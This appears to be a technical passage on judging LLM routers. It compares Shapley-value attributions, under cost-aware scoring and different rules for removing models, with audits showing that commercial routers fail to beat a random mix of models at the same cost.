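A router that saves money will disagree with Shapley values that measure only correct answers. Including cost in the score and recalculating the Shapley values tests whether this is the cause. Suppose each solved problem is worth 1, an attempt costs 0.1 with D1 or E and 0.5 with D2, and the system uses the cheapest model that can solve each problem. D1 alone is then worth 80 × 0.9 = 72, D2 alone is worth 40, and the two together are worth 72. The Shapley values become 52 for D1, 20 for D2 and 18 for E.

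The price now explains why the router prefers D1 to D2. D2 has a positive Shapley value even though the router never uses it, because it would be useful if D1 were missing.

Objectives that combine accuracy and price can produce choices that look like mistakes. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) simulated sending one fifth of the questions to an expensive model and the rest to a cheap one. Sending the next-hardest fifth to the expensive model gave an accuracy 6.3 points higher than sending the hardest fifth, because both models often fail on the hardest questions. Sending the questions with the shortest answers gave an accuracy only 1.6 points lower than sending the hardest, at 1.5% of the price. A router that keeps the hardest questions away from the expensive model may therefore be doing what its objective rewards, and the owner has to decide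 whether that objective is the right one.

### Removal rules that hide the disagreement

The Shapley values of 40, 40 and 20 assume perfect use of the models that remain. An analyst who runs the actual router on each coalition will get different values. Those values also depend on what happens to tasks the router would have sent to a missing model. The table shows three possibilities for the router that ignores the input.

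| What happens to a missing model's tasks | D1 | D2 | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any remaining model that can solve them does so | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| The router reassigns them using its learned weights | 36.7 | 36.7 | 6.7 |
| They fail | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Under the last rule, each model's Shapley value is the share of tasks it receives multiplied by its success rate. E gets zero because the router never uses it. The values then agree with the router about E, but only because they depend on the router's own choices, so agreement under this rule is not evidence that the router is right.

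Under the second rule, E gets a small positive value, which comes entirely from the coalition in which it is the only model available. That value reflects E's usefulness when the other models are down, but not the 20 additional problems the system would solve with a better router.

### Forcing the alternative

The most direct evidence against a router comes from running another component on tasks the router has already handled. The tool study used this method to show that GLM-5.1 had favoured the wrong tool. The comparison has to be made task by task, because totals can hide a router's mistakes. E solves only 20 of the 100 problems and the router's choices solve 80, but E's 20 are the ones the router's choices failed to solve.

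Even when a better choice has been found, retraining the router may not be worthwhile. According to *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026), a router is worth using only when the regret it avoids exceeds the extra cost of making its decisions. In the example, if reading the input costs the equivalent of 5 solved problems, retraining still yields a net gain of 15. If it costs the equivalent of 25, it is better to use D1 for everything and accept the loss.

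### What audits of routers have found

Some routers do worse than choosing between models at random. Wang and colleagues tested six commercial routers in 14 settings, using 800 questions on subjects from coding to office work. They compared each router with a rule that chose randomly between two good models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5, in the proportion that gave the same total cost. No router beat the random rule, and in 13 settings the router was significantly less accurate, by 1.4 to 10.5 percentage points. In the remaining setting, a router fitted to the team's own training data was about as accurate as the random rule.

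Several causes seem to have contributed. Most of the routers sent nearly all the questions from any one source to the same model, and their choices had little to do with how hard a question was. Many also spread questions across models that were not the best available at their price. The commercial routers still did not beat the random rule when it was limited to models they could use, so access to newer models does not explain the result.

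Wang and colleagues then built a router that chose between two models based on the difficulty of the question. It avoided the faults they had identified, but it was no more accurate than the random rule. With these models, choosing the right pair mattered much more than choosing which of the two answered each question. Comparing a router with a random mix of the same cost is therefore a good early check, since it needs no coalitions and can show that retraining is unlikely to help.

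A router can also go out of date. *ReForge* (2026) studies routers that choose among five algorithms for setting the quality of streamed video. On the kinds of network used for training, picking the best algorithm for each dataset scored only 0.0025 higher than always using one of them, Pensieve. On four new datasets the best algorithm varied, and neither router kept up. For each dataset, the paper shows how often each router picked each algorithm alongside the regret, which makes a neglected component easy to spot. It concludes that the routers would have to keep learning after deployment.

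A router chosen to replace a faulty one may have passed its test by luck. Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, simulated this decision with stored results from 19 groups of tasks. Each router had to keep its errors below a set limit while answering a minimum share of requests. The simulation chose the cheapest router that met both conditions on a separate test sample. It found one 92% of the time, but 32% of the chosen routers broke a condition on new requests. Cheap routers tend to be close to the limits, and picking the cheapest one that passes favours those with lucky results.

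Requiring candidates to clear both limits by ten percentage points cut the failures to 1.8%, and there was still a router to deploy 86% of the time. A more elaborate method that also allowed for the uncertainty in each estimate cut failures to 0.7% at almost the same deployment rate, though the routers it chose cost more to run than the cheapest ones. This method kept the cheapest apparent winner in only 9% of cases, chose a different router in 77%, and deployed none in the remaining 14%.
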